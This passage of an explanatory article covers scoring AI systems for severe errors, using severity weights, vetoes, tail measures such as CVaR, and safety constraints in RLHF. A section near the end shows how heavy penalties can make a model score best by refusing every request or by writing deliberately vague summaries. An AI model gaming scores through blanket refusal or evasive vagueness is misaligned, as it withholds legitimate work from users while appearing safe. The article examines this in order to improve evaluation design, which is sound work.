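| Mistral Large | 60.2 | 30.5% | 45.0 |

GPT-5.4 falls behind Gemini 3 Flash once the extra deduction exceeds about 14 points. At 50 points, it drops from third to seventh among the nine highest-scoring models. The two Claude models keep the top two places however large the deduction is, because both have higher scores and fewer unsafe responses than the other seven.

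Choosing the weight for severe errors means deciding whose losses count. A's developer would benefit from a low weight. The publisher pays for corrections, but the people of Ellesby, who might believe that their town owes £4 million, have no say. For medical advice, patients bear most of the harm and rarely take part in evaluations. The publisher could at least ask those affected how bad they consider such errors, perhaps with a standard gamble.

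An evaluator can make the weight less arbitrary by choosing it before seeing any results and publishing the break-even weight with the ranking. Readers who know that B wins at any weight above 5 can then decide whether a reversed verdict deserves a weight that high.

Raters also disagree about severity, so some labels will be wrong. Raters can miss most of A's severe errors without changing the ranking, because at 50 points B stays ahead as long as they label more than a tenth of them. False alarms can do more damage. If raters wrongly labelled 1% of B's summaries and none of A's, B would fall to 3.75, below A's 3.80. A second rater should therefore confirm each label before a system loses 50 points for it. This takes little time when few outputs have a label.

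### Equal error counts with unequal damage

Severity weights have been tested in text recognition. Developers of software that reads scanned pages usually measure its character error rate (CER), the number of wrong, missing or extra characters divided by the length of the correct text. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (Nguyen and Zang, 2026) points out that misreading "strategically" as "strategicallv" raises this rate as much as misreading "AGFD", an agency's acronym, as "ACFD". Any reader can correct the first error, but the second changes the agency's name with no obvious sign of a mistake.

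Their version replaces the count of errors with a sum of severities:

weighted error rate = (sum of the errors' severities) / (length of the correct text)

A language model rates the severity of each error from 0 to 1 by how hard it would be for a reader to notice and repair. An error gets the highest rating if the text is false but reads perfectly and gives no sign of a problem, as in the Ellesby swap.

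To test the measure, Nguyen and Zang chose pairs of transcriptions that the weighted and unweighted rates ranked in opposite orders, and asked readers which transcription was better. Readers agreed with the weighted rate on 71% of English pairs and 78% of Chinese pairs. They agreed with a stronger conventional measure, which ignores case, spacing and punctuation, on 58% and 60% respectively. In Vietnamese, the two measures did about equally well.

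Error severity also differed between systems that made the same number of errors in a line. The errors of general-purpose vision models were more severe on average than those of EasyOCR, an older program, in Chinese and Vietnamese, and less severe in English, French and Spanish. However, only 8 of the 24 comparisons were statistically significant, and the result did not meet the criterion the researchers had set in advance.

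For whole transcriptions, the conventional measure matched readers' ratings at least as well as the severity-weighted score did. Nguyen and Zang therefore recommend keeping the conventional measure as the main score and using severity to settle close calls and decide which errors to check first. When they sorted errors by severity, the top tenth contained 81% to 92% as much damage as the top tenth of the readers' own list.

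These weights measure how hard an error is to repair, not how much harm it does, so a wrong name in a footnote could count as much as a wrong dose. The readers rated errors on the same five levels as the language model, so their agreement with it shows that the model applied the scale much as people do, but not that the scale is the right one.

### Vetoes and pass marks

A veto fails an output for one severe error, however good the rest is. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, gives a task zero if the answer fails any mandatory criterion, and between 0.40 and 1 otherwise. It argues that a financial model with the wrong discount rate has negative value, however well it reads. By that argument, the flawed model should score lower than an empty page, but both would get zero.

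Giving 0 to every summary with a severe error doesn't change the publisher's ranking. A loses 4.30 points on each of those summaries, but it would have to lose more than 5 for B to rank higher. To change the ranking, the veto has to apply to the whole system. Britain's driving test applies this kind of veto to drivers. According to *Driving test faults and your result*, a learner can pass with up to 15 minor faults but not with a single serious or dangerous one.

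Rejecting every system that makes a severe error in testing would make the result depend heavily on the length of the test. System A would pass a test of 100 summaries 37% of the time, and almost any system would fail a long enough test. A better rule is to set a maximum rate of severe errors. For example, an evaluator could require 95% confidence that they occur in fewer than 0.5% of outputs, which takes about 600 outputs in a row without a severe error. System A would achieve that about once in 400 attempts.

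Vetoes also discard information. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, objects that a veto treats one missed requirement the same as twenty. It uses vetoes only for some kinds of task, where the core conclusion must be right. For all tasks, it reports a partial-credit score and a strict score that shows whether the answer meets every requirement. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to test people's skill with AI, says designers should justify their thresholds and examine false passes and false fails before using automatic failure for important decisions.

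If a model loses points in training for advice that delays urgent care, it may be able to earn them back by adding other useful details. A veto can prevent this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses a "failure clause" that cancels all the credit for one part of the score. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the entire reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. But a very poor answer and an excellent one with a single disqualifying error then get the same reward, so the model can't learn from that reward which of the two is closer to being acceptable.

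### Looking only at the worst outputs

The best-known tail measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average score of the worst share α of outputs. If Z is the score of a random output:

CVaR(α) = average of Z among outputs with Z ≤ q

Here q is the score that separates the worst α of outputs from the rest. With α at 100%, CVaR is the ordinary mean.

Suppose the worst tenth of ordinary summaries average 3.0 for both A and B, and the worst hundredth average 2.5. Raters give each severe error a 1.

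| Outputs included | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.27 | 4.25 |
| Worst 10% | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Worst 1% | 1.0 | 2.5 |

B now leads even on a scale from 1 to 5, because severe errors make up a larger share of the outputs being averaged. However, the tail contains the outputs that raters scored lowest, for whatever reason. If raters also gave a 1 to 1% of B's summaries because of clumsy prose, the systems would tie in the last row. A tail measure therefore still needs scores that place a reversed verdict below bad style.

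OpenAI's HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, has another kind of worst-case score, based on repeated attempts at the same question. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that the benchmark's scoring guides list criteria that add or subtract points. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on the benchmark dropped by a third. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) applied the same kind of measure to ten answers for each of 60 cases. When only the worst answer to each case counted, the score of MedGPT, a medical model, fell by about a third, and the scores of Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B fell by two-thirds.

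A large drop shows that a model's answers vary, but the worst one may only lack some useful detail. Repeating a task also makes an error easier to find only if the error doesn't occur every time. If A has a 1% chance of reversing the verdict each time it summarises a news item, ten attempts at an item will include at least one reversal 9.6% of the time. If it instead always reverses the verdict on the same 1% of news items, ten attempts at an item are no more likely to reveal the problem than one.

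### Limits on harm during training

A developer can set a limit on harm and train the model to be as helpful as possible within it. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on raters' judgements of helpfulness and a cost model on their judgements of harm, where a cost above zero meant that an answer was harmful. The raters compared answers separately for helpfulness and harm, as they did in later work by Ji and colleagues. Asking separately also raised agreement between raters from 62% for a single overall choice to 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety.

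They wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Because that is hard to guarantee in training, they limited the average instead:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

The developer can raise d to make the limit stricter. During training, the weight on harm rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls once it complies. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. The highest and lowest improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable weight in comparisons judged by GPT-4. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers to safety-focused prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%, and human raters also found the answers more helpful.

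Limiting only the average cost lets safe answers offset dangerous ones. Suppose each of A's ordinary summaries has a cost of −1 and each severe error a cost of 50. The average cost is −0.49, which is within a limit of zero, so A passes and wins because its prose is better. The costs may also understate severity, because the cost model learns only from safety labels and ordinal choices.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a test on prompts held back from training. Their method returns the model only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit, and otherwise returns no model. This guards against an estimate of average harm that is too low by chance, but the test can still fail when severe errors are rare. If a severe error had a cost of 150, A's true average would be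 0.51, over the limit. Yet a test with 100 prompts would often include no severe error, and A would then pass easily.

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) replaced the limit on average cost with a comparison of the trained and original models across the whole range of costs. Ideally, the trained model would be no more likely than the original to exceed any level of cost, from trivial to catastrophic. In practice, the method adds up the improvements across the range and requires the total to reach a set amount. It doesn't subtract any increases in cost from that total, although the researchers say these increases typically shrink towards zero during training.

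The method can also put all the weight on the worst answers, as CVaR does. According to the cost model used in training, 97% of that version's answers were safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. Its worst answers improved, but it had a higher average cost and was less helpful than Safe RLHF. On a separate set of harmful prompts, GPT-4o-mini judged it less harmful than Safe RLHF 29% of the time and more harmful 25% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

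### Training on the worst answers

Developers can also make CVaR the goal of training. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) did this with GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older models. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, note that such methods fix α during training. They instead trained a single model that takes α as an input, using an equivalent formula:

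CVaR(α) = the largest possible value, over all cut-offs η, of: η − (1/α) × average of max(η − Z, 0)

Only answers that score below η affect the last term, so training can adjust the cut-off and the model together. A hospital could then choose a small α. Liu and colleagues warn that too much caution can make creative writing less varied, so a novelist could choose a larger value. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also sets the trade-off between helpfulness and harm when the model is used, without retraining it.

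Liu and colleagues' method takes the worst answers to each prompt but still averages the results across prompts. A model that always gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000 would therefore be penalized only slightly.

The model also has to produce severe errors during training before it can learn to avoid them. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that ordinary sampling rarely produces very bad outputs. Its method trains a second sampler to produce them more often, which gives the main model more failures to learn from.

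Severity weights can serve as rewards too, but the best weights for ranking systems may not be the best for training them. Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, used an automated metric to label each word of a translation as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. They then tried several sets of rewards on English-to-French translation:

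| Rewards for correct, minor, major and critical | Change from one level to the next | Quality after training (COMET-22) |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | Gentle | 87.17 |
| −1, −2, −4, −8 | Gentle | 85.90 |
| 0, −1, −5, −25 | Steep | 85.97 |
| 25, 5, 1, 0 | Steep | 82.20 |

The same model scored 86.01 before this stage of training, so only the first set clearly helped. Ramos and colleagues conclude that abrupt jumps between rewards can make learning unstable. But steepness can't be the whole explanation, because the two sets of mostly negative rewards did about equally well even though one was steep and the other gentle. The table also shows only average quality, and steep penalties might have prevented some critical errors without raising the average.

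### When a refusal gets the best score

Heavy penalties can make refusing the best strategy. Suppose that a refusal scores 1, which is 3.30 points less than A's usual summary scores. With a 50-point penalty, A scores higher by refusing whenever the risk of a severe error exceeds 6.6%, and refusing may be sensible when a judgment is unusually confusing. With a 500-point penalty, the threshold falls to 0.66%. A's average risk is 1%, so it would score higher by refusing every request than by answering every one.

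An easier way to avoid the penalty is to write vague summaries. "The Court of Appeal has ruled in a dispute between Ellesby and Northgate Water" can't name the wrong payer because it doesn't mention who pays. If raters gave summaries like this a 3 and the penalty exceeded 130 points, A would score higher by always being vague.

If a reversed verdict is as bad as losing 500 points of quality, the publisher is better off without A's summaries, so refusing is correct. The usual mistake is to treat missing information as harmless, which would be dangerous in medicine. Wu and colleagues' hypothetical adviser risked severe harm in 37% of cases by always recommending nothing.

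Evaluators can count omissions as severe errors. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test for chatbots that support caregivers, automatically fails a system that doesn't respond to a statement such as "I want to die". For the court reports, an evaluator could treat a summary that doesn't mention who has to pay as a serious failure. But prompting systems to include more doesn't always help. Wu and colleagues found that it improved the scores of general-purpose models but worsened those of specialised clinical tools.

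### A severe-error rate beside the score

Any single score still hides the trade-off between ordinary quality and severe errors. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested AI agents, which take actions such as issuing refunds. Their safety score is:

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Rabanser and colleagues' safety score counts a low-severity violation as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. Because the high-severity violations would barely lower an average with other measures, the researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate requirement.

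The simplest figure to report separately is the severe-error rate, which needs a confidence interval because a few errors can change it a lot. The table shows 95% intervals for A and B, assuming the errors appear exactly as often as expected.

| Outputs checked per system | A's severe errors | A's interval | B's severe errors | B's interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 0.2% to 2.9% | 0 | 0% to 1.2% |
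| 3,000 | 30 | 0.7% to 1.4% | 0 | 0% to 0.1% |

With 300 outputs from each system, the evidence that B is safer is weak. If both had the same error rate, all three errors would come from one system about a quarter of the time. A 50-point weight wouldn't solve this, because one more error in 300 outputs would lower A's score by 0.17, over three times its lead on ordinary summaries.

Checking 3,000 outputs is often affordable. At three minutes each and $15 an hour, it would cost $2,250 per system. The publisher could then apply its own costs to the results. At the earlier figure of £200 per reversed verdict, A's errors would cost roughly £140 to £280 per 100 summaries and B's at most about £25. That difference is far larger than the £5 that A's better prose is worth.
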